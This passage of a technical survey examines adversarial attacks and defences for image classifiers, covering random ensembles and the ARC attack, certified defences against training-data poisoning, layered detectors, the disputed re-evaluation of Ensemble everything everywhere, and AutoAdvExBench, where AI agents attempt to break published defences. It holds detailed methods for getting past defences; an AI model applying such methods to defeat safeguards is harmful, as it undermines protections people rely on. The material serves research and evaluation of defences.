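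The argument depends on the penalty. Pinot and colleagues show a case without it in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary and the defender can do no better than keep the original classifier. Their second theorem also does not cover attackers who randomise.

### Two networks

Two networks, each chosen half the time, give the simplest example of the gain from random choice. For any image, the attacker is in one of five positions. The shares below are invented for illustration, and the last three columns give the chance of a correct answer under the best attack.

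| What the attacker can do within the budget | Share of images | Network 1 alone | Network 2 alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool neither | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fool only network 1 | 5% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Fool only network 2 | 9% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Fool either, but not with the same change | 20% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Fool both with one change | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All images | 100% | 50% | 46% | 58% |

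On images where only one of the two networks can be fooled, choosing a network at random gives the average of their accuracies. Random choice beats that average only on images where the attacker can fool each network but needs a different change for each. Even on those images, the worst-case accuracy is one half, because the attacker can target one network and succeed whenever it is chosen.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the exact condition. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which the attacker can fool each network, and let s be the share where the attacker can fool either but not both at once. Random choice beats the better network if and only if

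s > |η₁ − η₂|.

Equal odds are then optimal, and the error under attack is (η₁ + η₂ − s)/2. In the table this is (0.50 + 0.54 − 0.20)/2 = 0.42. If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better network. With two networks, uneven odds never give a lower error than the better of these two strategies.

The 58% also holds only if the attacker has one try. An attacker who can resubmit the same image, as in the tests of diffusion purifiers, will eventually get the vulnerable network. Accuracy then falls towards 41%, the share of images on which neither network can be fooled, which is lower than with either network alone.

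### Why the standard attack overrated random ensembles

Pinot and colleagues turned their theorem into a defence called boosted adversarial training. They adversarially train one network, then train a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made for the first. For each input, they use the first network with probability 0.8 and the second otherwise. Their evaluation looked sound because they ran 100 steps of PGD on the exact average loss of the two networks, so the attack needed no sampling. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031, they reported 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone.

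A rough calculation casts doubt on the 55%. Dbouk and Shanbhag assume the attacker can fool the second network on every image. Suppose the first is as robust as the 42% baseline. On the 58% of images where the attacker can fool the first network, doing so leaves at most a 20% chance of a correct answer. On the other 42%, fooling the second network leaves an 80% chance. The average is at most 0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8, or about 45%.

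*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) explains why PGD missed this vulnerability. For linear classifiers, the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the members' gradients. PGD therefore attacks a classifier that combines the members and may not itself belong to the ensemble.

Suppose an image lies at (0, 0) and the l2 budget is 1. Network 1 makes a mistake when the first coordinate exceeds 0.8, and network 2 when the second does. If both are equally confident, the average gradient points along the diagonal and PGD ends at about (0.71, 0.71), which fools neither. Moving to (1, 0) fools network 1, so the ensemble's true worst-case accuracy is 50%, although the PGD test gives 100%.

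Their own attack, ARC, works through the networks one at a time:

1. Start with the network that the system chooses most often.
2. Approximate the network as linear near the current point, and find the direction to its nearest decision boundary.
3. Add that direction to the perturbation found so far, with enough weight to cross the boundary if it is within reach, and rescale to the allowed step.
4. Keep the change only if the ensemble's average accuracy does not rise.
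5. Go on to the next network, and repeat the whole round for a set number of steps.

They proved that, for linear classifiers that all label the image correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that lowers the average accuracy whenever one exists. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee. They then rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' defence and compared the two attacks on it.

| Data, budget and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random ensemble, PGD on the average loss | Random ensemble, ARC |
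|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ImageNet, 4/255, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

Under ARC, the random ensemble is worse than its own first network in every row, so the best policy is never to use the second. Adding ten random restarts to PGD did not reveal the problem. It left 62.95% accuracy on the ResNet-20 ensemble, slightly more than PGD without restarts, because a higher average loss doesn't mean that more networks are fooled. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) also reports that a carefully designed attack gets round the defence.

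Low transfer between networks does not guarantee that a random choice among them will withstand the same attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks trained with DVERGE. Each labelled about 87% of images correctly when the perturbations were made for the other two. Choosing among the three at random gave 43.36% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 14.88% under ARC. Accuracy would have been at least about 67% if no perturbation had fooled more than one network.

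### How much random choice can gain

For any number of networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved limits in both directions. Order the networks so that η₁ is the smallest error under attack and η_M the largest. However the defender sets the odds, the random ensemble's error lies between

the smallest of η₁/1, η₂/2, …, η_M/M

and η_M. The lower limit is reachable only if perturbations hardly ever fool two networks at once. The upper limit means that random choice can never be worse than the worst member. Averaging the members' outputs has no such guarantee. If an attacker can fool one network on half the images and the other on the rest, confident mistakes could carry the average on every image, while random choice would still be right half the time.

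Their training method, BARRE, starts with an adversarially trained network and trains each new one on adversarial examples made against the whole random ensemble so far. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, BARRE reached 52.13% accuracy under ARC at 8/255, compared with 48.72% for one network. If all four were as robust as the first, the theoretical ceiling would be about 87%. Four networks adversarially trained separately, with no attempt to make them differ, reached 51.43%, so most of the gain came from having four robust networks.

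The better argument for BARRE is that it needs less computation. A conventional ensemble that runs all four networks reached 52.15%, almost the same, with four times the computation per image. Both figures may be too high. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) argues that existing attacks on random ensembles lack at least one of two properties that a sound attack should have, and proposes a new attack.

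Results for decision trees are more hopeful. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) attacks sets of varied trees by searching every joint decision region, which is not possible for deep networks. The attack became less effective on each tree as it had to fool more of them together, and because the search was exhaustive, a weak optimiser can't explain this.

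A fixed rule may do as well as a random one. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that with two classes, every random ensemble has a fixed weighted vote that is at least as robust against an attacker who pays no penalty. For two networks chosen with equal odds, the proof needs only two rules:

- answer "dog" if either network does;
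- answer "dog" only if both do.

If the attacker can make either network misread an image, but not both at once, only the first rule fails on a cat and only the second fails on a dog. On every image, the average error of the two rules equals the error of random choice, so over a data set at least one of them does at least as well as random choice. The rules run both networks, though, while random choice runs only one.

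The proof fails for more than two classes, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a small multiclass example in which a random classifier beats every fixed one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Heredia and Sammut, 2025) concludes that randomness can be crucial in that setting. A defender can also make the random draws once, in advance, and take a majority vote over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that this vote performs close to the random classifier if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations.

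### Votes that survive tampered training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training set so that the finished network makes a chosen mistake. Voting gives a simple proof against this. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, build the ensemble as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values.
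2. Train one network on each group, with the examples in sorted order and the random seed fixed.
3. Return the class with the most votes, and break ties by a fixed order of the classes.

Adding or removing an example changes one group. The assignment of every other example stays the same, and training is deterministic, so the other k − 1 networks come out identical. At worst, the affected network switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer survives any

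⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

additions and removals, where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a picture, with 35 for "cat", 10 for "dog" and 5 for other classes. After 12 additions or removals the count is at worst 23 to 22, and "cat" still wins. A thirteenth could make the count 22 to 23, and "dog" would win.

Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, because the new version may fall into a different group. The guarantee then covers six altered examples, not 12. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method tolerates 12 changed labels. It assigns images to groups without using their labels, so each changed label affects only one network.

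The variant also lets every network learn from all the images without their labels, which makes a large difference. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, and its last column shows the largest attack for which at least half the test images are both labelled correctly and certified.

| Method | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Certified attack size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any tampering | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 additions or removals |
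| Any tampering | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 additions or removals |
| Label changes only | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 labels |
| Label changes only | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 labels |

Using more networks allows a larger certificate but leaves fewer training examples for each one. Against general tampering on CIFAR-10, 250 networks do worse than 50 on both measures. Nine examples are only 0.018% of the training set. The vote of 50 networks is also far less accurate than an ordinary network.

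Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong published a certificate for bagging in 2020, at about the same time. Their random samples overlap, so one poisoned example can reach several networks. If every sample were as large as the training set, the example would reach most of the networks, so a useful certificate needs much smaller samples. The resulting guarantee holds only with high probability, and Levine and Feizi report that its median size was smaller than theirs on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

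*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificate by dividing the data more finely and using each part in several networks. One poisoned example then affects a fixed group of networks, but some of these may already vote for the wrong class, so the attacker cannot take a correct vote from them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also describes hash bagging, which aims at collective robustness. Levine and Feizi allow the attacker to choose a different set of poisoned examples for each test image, but a real attacker usually has to choose one set for all of them.

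Better voting may not improve the guarantees much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can withstand only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If that is true, both partition methods are within a constant factor of the best possible when used with the most data-efficient learner. Larger certificates would then have to come mainly from networks that learn from less data, as in the label-only variant.

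### Why the proof does not cover a changed test image

The certificate compares two ensembles, one trained on clean data and one on tampered data, on the same input, so it doesn't cover changes to the input itself. Each training example affects only one network, but all 50 classify the test image, so an attacker who changes the image by up to 8/255 per colour value can affect every vote at once. The proof doesn't rule out a 35 to 10 vote becoming 0 to 50. Giving the networks separate training data doesn't prevent this, since adversarial examples still transfer between networks with no training images in common.

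In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons some training images and later adds a trigger, such as a small pattern, to a test image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that voting protects against these attacks only if the trigger would fail without any poisoned data. If an ensemble trained on clean data already misclassifies the image with the trigger, the certificate guarantees that the poisoned ensemble gives the same wrong answer.

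The counting argument can work at test time if each voter receives only a small part of the image. Levine and Feizi derived their method from randomised ablation, which hides most of the pixels from the classifier on each vote. A changed pixel affects only the votes in which it is visible, and on ImageNet randomised ablation certifies the median test image against 16 altered pixels. An attacker who may change every pixel slightly can affect every vote, so defending against such changes requires a different proof, such as the one used in randomised smoothing.

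## Combining several defences

Detectors, purifiers and ensembles work in different ways, so a designer might combine them and hope that each stops attacks the others miss. MagNet combined a detector and a reformer in 2017, and Carlini and Wagner got past both in the same year.

### How much a layer adds

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual argument for layering defences, which is that miss rates multiply if the layers fail independently. Three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would then let through only 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through and two of the detectors add nothing. If at least one detector catches each attack, none get through. Protection therefore depends on how much the misses overlap as well as on the individual miss rates.

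False alarms also accumulate when a system rejects every image that any of its detectors rejects. If three detectors each reject 5% of clean images, the system rejects about 14% of clean images when the false alarms are independent and 15% when they never coincide.

Even independent layers protect less than the 0.1% figure suggests, because multiplying their failure rates only gives the result for a fixed set of attacks. As with ensembles, a white-box attacker can search for one perturbation that defeats every layer, so the layers protect an image only if no perturbation within the budget gets past all of them.

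### Joining weak defences

Warren He and colleagues tested combined defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Besides the ensemble of specialists, they attacked a feature-squeezing detector that combines rounding with smoothing. They also combined three detectors that were not designed to work together, rejecting an image if any of the three did. The table gives the average l2 change that their adaptive attack needed, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

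| Combination | Data | No defence | Strongest part alone | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding and smoothing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 (rounding) | 4.76 |
| Rounding and smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 (rounding) | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | | 0.18 |

The attack on the three detectors needed about 60% more distortion than an attack on the undefended network, but its distortion of 0.18 is still far below the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The MNIST distortion of 4.76 has about the same L2 norm as turning 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, although He and colleagues call it very small.

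The second row looks impossible, because an image that passes the joint detector normally has to fool the network after rounding too, so beating the whole system should never take a smaller change to the image than beating rounding alone. The 0.945 for rounding alone is therefore probably too high. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack ignored the rounding step and relied on repeated random starts to find images that worked. All the distances in the table are upper limits on the change an attacker needs, and the 23% gain on MNIST may partly reflect the same weakness in the search. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images also had a lower average disagreement than clean ones (0.168 against 0.225), so they looked more normal to the detector.

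To explain the small gains, He and colleagues built adversarial examples against each of the three detectors alone and tested them on the other two. The detectors were a network that takes pixels as input, a network that takes the classifier's hidden activations as input, and the kernel density score.

| Examples built to pass | Passed the pixel network | Passed the activation network | Passed kernel density |
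|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation network | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Of the adversarial examples built to evade the activation network, 51% also evaded the pixel network and 92% evaded kernel density. At least 43% must therefore have evaded all three detectors, although the attacker targeted only one.

Shared weaknesses only partly explain why combining networks protects less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. The specialist design has one network for each class's most common confusions and another for all the remaining classes. Any target class therefore belongs to ten specialists, and with the generalist the attacker has to fool eleven networks. If these behaved like unrelated linear classifiers, fooling all eleven would take √11, or about 3.3, times the l2 change needed to fool one. The attack needed 1.8 times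 the change for one network, so shared weaknesses did help the attacker, but without them the required change would still have been only about three times as large.

*ATHENA* (2020) trains one classifier for each of many input transformations and combines their outputs. It argues that weak defences complement one another as their number and variety grow. However, *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) designed adaptive attacks against transformation-based ensembles and concluded that these ensembles are less robust than expected.

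More recently, Wang and colleagues also warned that switching at random between purifiers may not help, since one perturbation can work on most of them. They propose that designers aim for defences with different weaknesses, but they did not test whether perturbations carry over between families, for example from adversarial training to purification. They expect detectors to behave differently because a detector acts like a separate two-class classifier. A purifier may therefore combine better with a detector than with a second purifier, but He and colleagues found that detectors can share weaknesses with one another.

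### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, put several of these ideas inside one classifier:

1. Shrink the image to widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, enlarge each copy back to 32, and stack the four copies, which gives 12 colour channels instead of 3.
2. Shift the copies by up to three pixels, add random noise, and slightly change their contrast and colour.
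3. Run a network fine-tuned on such stacks, and use a small linear classifier at each layer to get a separate prediction from it.
4. Combine the predictions with a voting rule called CrossMax.

They argue that the layers can serve as voters because they fail on different inputs. When they attacked the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network, most earlier layers still recognised the original class. Attacks on early layers mostly failed to fool middle and late layers, and attacks on middle layers failed to fool the others. Each attack targeted only one layer, though, so the results show low transfer between layers but don't rule out an attack that fools many layers at once.

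CrossMax is meant to stop one very confident mistake from determining the ensemble's prediction. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest resulting score across layers from every layer's score for that class. The class's final score is the third-highest value among the layers, or the median when the ensemble consists of separate networks of similar quality.

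| | Cat, raw | Dog, raw | Cat, after subtraction | Dog, after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 (fooled) | 0 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Network 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Network 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | 3.7 | 8 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −3 |

Averaging the raw scores gives "dog", and CrossMax gives "cat". The second subtraction changes nothing here because each class is already the top-scoring class in at least one network.

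The median also makes the system harder to attack with gradients, whether or not it improves robustness. Each class's score comes from one network at a time, so its gradient carries no information about the others, and the chosen network can change as the image changes. In a test that used the same ten ordinary networks throughout, accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 4% with neither subtraction, 22% with both, and 0% with both in the opposite order. A gradient-based attack can't show whether the 22% comes from a better vote or a less useful gradient.

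Fort and Lakshminarayanan's strongest version combines three such self-ensembles. They tested it using the AutoAttack settings for randomised defences, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best RobustBench entry they compared with | 73.71% | 42.67% |
| Their ensemble, no adversarial training | 71.88% | 48.16% |
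| Their ensemble, light adversarial training | 78.13% | 51.28% |

Matching the results of years of work on adversarial training without using it would have been a major advance. Attacks on the ensemble also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class, instead of noise, and this was presented as further support for the defence.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images and have a margin of error of seven or eight points, so the 4.4-point lead over the best entry is not reliable. The scoring was also generous. On CIFAR-100, the paper's table lists 37.32% accuracy for the second of the two attacks, below both the 48.16% headline figure and the best RobustBench entry. The headline figure is probably higher because it comes from running the finished images through the network again, when new random draws can restore the right answer.

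### The re-evaluation and its bug

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (November 2024) that the defence was not robust. They traced its apparent strength to gradient masking, caused by the randomness and the CrossMax vote together. The first version of their paper reported accuracy near zero, but the attack code had a bug.

Fort (2025) explains the error in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Each round clipped the perturbation to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total allowed change grew with every round. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to obscure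 the image. Comparing the final image with the original would have revealed the mistake.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues acknowledged the bug and published corrected results in February 2025. With the limit enforced, accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, about the level of random guessing, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The correction raised their figures but did not change their conclusion.

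Fort objects that the original re-evaluation used a weak demonstration model from a public notebook. Fort's own attack, kept within 8/255, reduced a stronger model that votes over all 54 layers to a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than the earlier 14%, but it comes from a different model. It is also less than half of the 48% first claimed and about half of what the best adversarially trained network in the comparison achieved. Most of the gain disappeared under a proper attack run by the defence's own designer, which is stronger evidence against the defence than the dispute over the exact figure might suggest.

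Fort also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. In a lecture, Fort showed attacked images of a house and a sea, which the model called a road and a mountain, and the audience agreed with the model. But they saw only two images and chose from a short list of classes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that an attack at this budget makes the original label wrong for roughly 10% of CIFAR-10 images. The share could be higher on CIFAR-100, where many classes are similar, but it would have to be several times higher to explain a fall from 48% to 14%.

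Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues tested only models without adversarial training, so the claims of 78% and 51% for the adversarially trained version are still based on AutoAttack, which overestimated the accuracy of other randomised defences.

### Combinations that include adversarial training

Some newer combinations still showed a gain under their designers' own adaptive attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* combines two detection tests. The recovery test uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last one. A large reconstruction error suggests an adversarial input. The logit test transforms the image slightly and measures how much the output changes relative to the hidden activations. The detector converts both scores to a common scale and adds their squares.

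The paper attacks the classifier and the fused score together, using BPDA where the score has no useful gradient. The table gives the paper's lowest figure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, alongside an older detector, BEYOND.

| System | 5% of clean images rejected | 25% of clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fused detector, ordinary classifier | 20.72% | 44.48% |
| Fused detector, adversarially trained classifier | 93.32% | 93.97% |
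| BEYOND, ordinary classifier | | 19.45% |
| BEYOND, adversarially trained classifier | | 93.20% |

These percentages differ from ordinary robust accuracy because they cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and count every rejected attack as a success for the defence. Even so, two quite different detectors reach nearly the same figure when combined with an adversarially trained classifier, and both do badly without one, so most of the gain comes from the classifier.

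Whether combining two tests helps depends on the attack. Under the orthogonal method of Bryniarski and colleagues, the fused detector kept 33.70% at a 5% false-positive rate, against about 17% for either test alone. Under the paper's own combined attack, with half of all clean images rejected, the recovery test alone kept 75.56%, the logit test alone 46.48% and the fused score 68.53%, so adding the logit test to the recovery test weakened the defence.

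The 93% may also fall under a better attack. The attack was tested with three weights on the detector's score (0.25, 0.5 and 1) and was strongest at 1, so larger weights should have been tried too. The paper lists stronger attacks on the detector as future work. It also reports that the gradients for fooling the classifier and passing the recovery test point in nearly opposite directions, with a median cosine of −0.76, but this figure is for images on which an ordinary PGD attack has already succeeded. On clean images, where an adaptive attack starts, the median is −0.03, so the two goals hardly conflict at first.

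Adversarial training also keeps its own limits when combined with other defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it remains robust in practice, but that this robustness does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation. For example, the low-frequency attack of Kassis and colleagues got past DiffPure and an adversarially trained classifier together. Adding a layer of defence can also do harm, as the compressor CRDR did when placed in front of adversarially trained networks.

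*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) tries to train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. It places four small learned filters in front of an unchanged classifier and uses them as a random ensemble. Training penalises the squared cosine between the gradients that pass through different filters, so that a perturbation built for one should fail on the others. It also includes adversarial examples made for the bare classifier. On ImageNet at 4/255, the paper reports 74.30% accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-v2, a convolutional network, but the attacker in that test was unaware of the filters. It also reports that the defence beats adversarial training and diffusion purifiers under adaptive attacks.

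Their theorem bounds how well a perturbation built for one filter transfers to the others. It does not cover an attacker who averages the gradients of all four, which is easy with so few filters. The claim to beat adversarial training is also a reason for caution. The filters have two layers each and about 3,500 parameters in total, whereas adversarial training usually adjusts every weight in a large network. The classifier behind them is an ordinary network of a kind that normally keeps almost no accuracy at this budget. The loss also includes adversarial examples, so the reported accuracy does not show how much the diverging gradients contribute. An attack on all four filters together, by someone other than the designers, would test both points.

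## How often published defences are broken

Few defences are tested with attacks built by anyone other than their designers. Four studies have run such attacks on groups of defences, 41 in all. Carlini and Wagner, Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues carried out the first three between 2017 and 2020. The fourth, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022), re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation or another iterative procedure on every input before classifying it.

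| Study | How the researchers chose the defences | Tested | Fell | What counts as falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner (2017) | Detectors from seven papers | 10 | 10 | An attacker who knows the detector gets past it |
| Athalye and colleagues (2018) | Every paper at the ICLR 2018 conference that argued for white-box robustness without a proof | 9 | 7 | Accuracy falls far below the claim at the designers' own budget (one defence fell only partly) |
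| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each kind of idea | 13 | 13 | Accuracy falls substantially below the claim |
| Croce and colleagues (2022) | Recent defences that adapt at test time | 9 | 9 | Accuracy falls below the claim, by 5 to 52 points |

That makes 39 broken defences out of 41. The other two are both forms of adversarial training, the 2018 PGD method and cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made for one network to the training data of a second. Cascade adversarial training kept only 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.015, about half the usual one. Athalye and colleagues left it out of their seven because it did not rely on obfuscated gradients, but a defence can avoid obfuscated gradients without being robust.

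### Detectors, purifiers and ensembles

The table below counts the 41 defences by how they work. A few could go in more than one row. Thermometer encoding, for example, recodes the input but appears under "other".

| Family | Tested | Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 15 | 15 |
| Input transformation and purification | 14 | 14 |
| Ensembles | 3 | 3 |
| Other, including adversarial training | 9 | 7 |

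The evidence is broadest for detectors, covering ten broken in 2017, then LID, and four that Tramèr and colleagues evaded in 2020, including one that tests class scores under noise. The count for purifiers ends in 2022, just as diffusion models arrived, but later re-tests of DiffPure and related defences also lowered their claimed robustness.

The four studies include only three ensembles: adaptive diversity promoting, a method based on error-correcting codes, and EMPIR, which combines networks of different numerical precision. None of them trains its members on different subsets of the images, so the studies include no direct test of bagging or partitioning. The evidence against those two methods comes from the transfer experiments and from attacks on individual ensembles, such as the 2017 ensemble of specialists and *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

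### Nine defences that adapt at test time

Seven of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested purify the input, and the other two adjust the network's internal activations. Most of them solve a small optimisation problem for each image, using between one and 40 gradient steps. All figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except those for Zhuotong Chen and colleagues, which are at 2/255.

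| Designers | What happens at test time | Claimed | Re-tested | Same network without the defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | A layer solves a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Zhuotong Chen and colleagues | Corrections to each layer's activations | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu and colleagues | The image moves to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
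| Alfarra and colleagues | The image moves to raise confidence in the current label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | The image moves until two altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | The image moves towards what a second network rates as clean | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang and colleagues | The same, using the classifier's activations | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
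| Mao and colleagues | The image moves to fit a self-supervised objective | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon and colleagues | A learned model removes added noise, ten times over | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The column for the network alone matters most. In the five rows where that network was already adversarially trained, the defence never improved on it. Croce and colleagues conclude that four of these defences weaken the network. But a gap of one or two points is only ten or twenty images in a test of 1,000, so only Hwang and colleagues' purifier, which lost 5.5 points, clearly did harm. The other three required extra computation and brought no improvement.

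In the other four rows, the network alone had little or no robustness, and only Yoon and colleagues' purifier added much. With that purifier, accuracy under attack was 33.7%, well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. The attack used only ten steps, so a longer one might lower the accuracy further.

Several of the inflated claims came from the default behaviour of the AutoAttack software, which returns an image unaltered unless the attack changes a correct label to a wrong one. If a network labels 85% of clean images correctly and 54% of attacked ones, AutoAttack alters only the 31% that make up the difference. A designer who then tests a defended version of the network on the whole batch is mostly testing it on clean images. Kang and colleagues' defence scored 60.9% in this kind of test. It scored 52.2% when Croce and colleagues instead transferred, for every image, perturbations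 that raised the network's loss as far as possible, whether or not they had fooled it.

Mao and colleagues' defence shows the same error and a second one. It scored 67.0% on the images that AutoAttack returned and 63.9% on properly transferred ones. An attack on the full system, using BPDA and 16 random draws per step, reduced its score to 58.4%.

Zhuotong Chen and colleagues argued that an adaptive attack on their defence was infeasible, because differentiating through its optimisation was too hard and the attacker would have to force the corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% accuracy under the designers' own oblivious attack, compared with the published 50%. When they treated the corrections as constants in computing the gradient, a crude approximation, accuracy fell to 9.5% with the same 20 steps. A stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

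Alfarra and colleagues' defence could not have worked even in principle, because it moves each image so that the network becomes more confident in the label it already gives, which almost never changes the label. An attack that uses only labels therefore works equally well with and without the defence, leaving accuracy at 66.6% in both cases. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network lowered both accuracies to 63.7%. The defence appeared to help because the loss is flat around a very confident prediction, which weakens attacks that use gradients or scores.

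### What the counts do not show

None of the studies selected its defences at random from the literature, so 39 out of 41 doesn't show that a new defence has about a 95% chance of failing.

Athalye and colleagues came closest to measuring how often published defences are broken, because they took every eligible paper from one conference. They left out two defences with proofs and one claimed to resist only attackers without access to the model. Counting those three, they broke seven of twelve. They also included LID, which its designers had not proposed as a defence as such.

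Tramèr and colleagues required that a paper illustrate a clear idea, and when they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported every defence they selected, so none was dropped for resisting attack. But choosing papers by how they are likely to fail favours those with a visible weakness. They also required acceptance at a leading conference, which has the opposite effect because it excludes weak papers that reviewers had rejected. The untested defences could therefore easily be worse.

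Publication adds another bias. Carlini and colleagues note in the AutoAdvExBench paper that researchers don't usually consider breaking one defence worth publishing, so attack papers group together many breaks that teach the same lesson. Researchers who try to break a defence and fail have even less to publish.

"Broken" also covers very different outcomes. Wu and colleagues' purifier lost 4.7 points of accuracy, while random resizing on ImageNet fell to zero accuracy. AutoAdvExBench counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack is below half its clean accuracy. By that rule, four of Croce and colleagues' nine defences are certainly broken, and four others are not, because they keep more than 50% accuracy under attack. Those four pass because each is built on an adversarially trained network, which the rule does not take into account. The 2018 PGD network passes by less than half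 a point.

The tally of broken defences combines three different findings. All but two of the 41 defences had inflated claims or failed to stop an attacker who knew about them. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined added no robustness over a baseline model. Some defences, such as Yoon and colleagues' purifier, added robustness, but less than adversarial training does.

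### Code that no longer runs, and AI agents as attackers

Most of the literature has never had an outside test. To build AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues started from nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and narrowed them down in stages:

1. A simple text classifier left just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples.
2. A language model picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence.
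3. The researchers kept 211 that were certainly defences, had public code and differed enough from one another.
4. They managed to run 46 of them, each after at most a few hours of work.

The tally covers 41 defences, about one for every 40 of the 1,652 candidate papers. This ratio is rough because the language model included some papers that did not present defences. RobustBench tests many more models, but its rules exclude many purifiers.

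Only 22% of the 211 ran. The rest usually failed because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing or training the model. Carlini and colleagues stress that these failures are not evidence against the papers' results. But outsiders can no longer easily check most of those results, including ones that might have held up.

AI agents could make such checks cheap. In the first version of the benchmark, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The best agent on research code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far with the 51 implementations:

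| Stage | Defences that reached it |
|---|---|
| Runs the defence on an image and gets class scores | 31 |
| Obtains a gradient through it | 22 |
| Finds adversarial examples with a single FGSM step | 13 |
| Breaks it with PGD | 11 |

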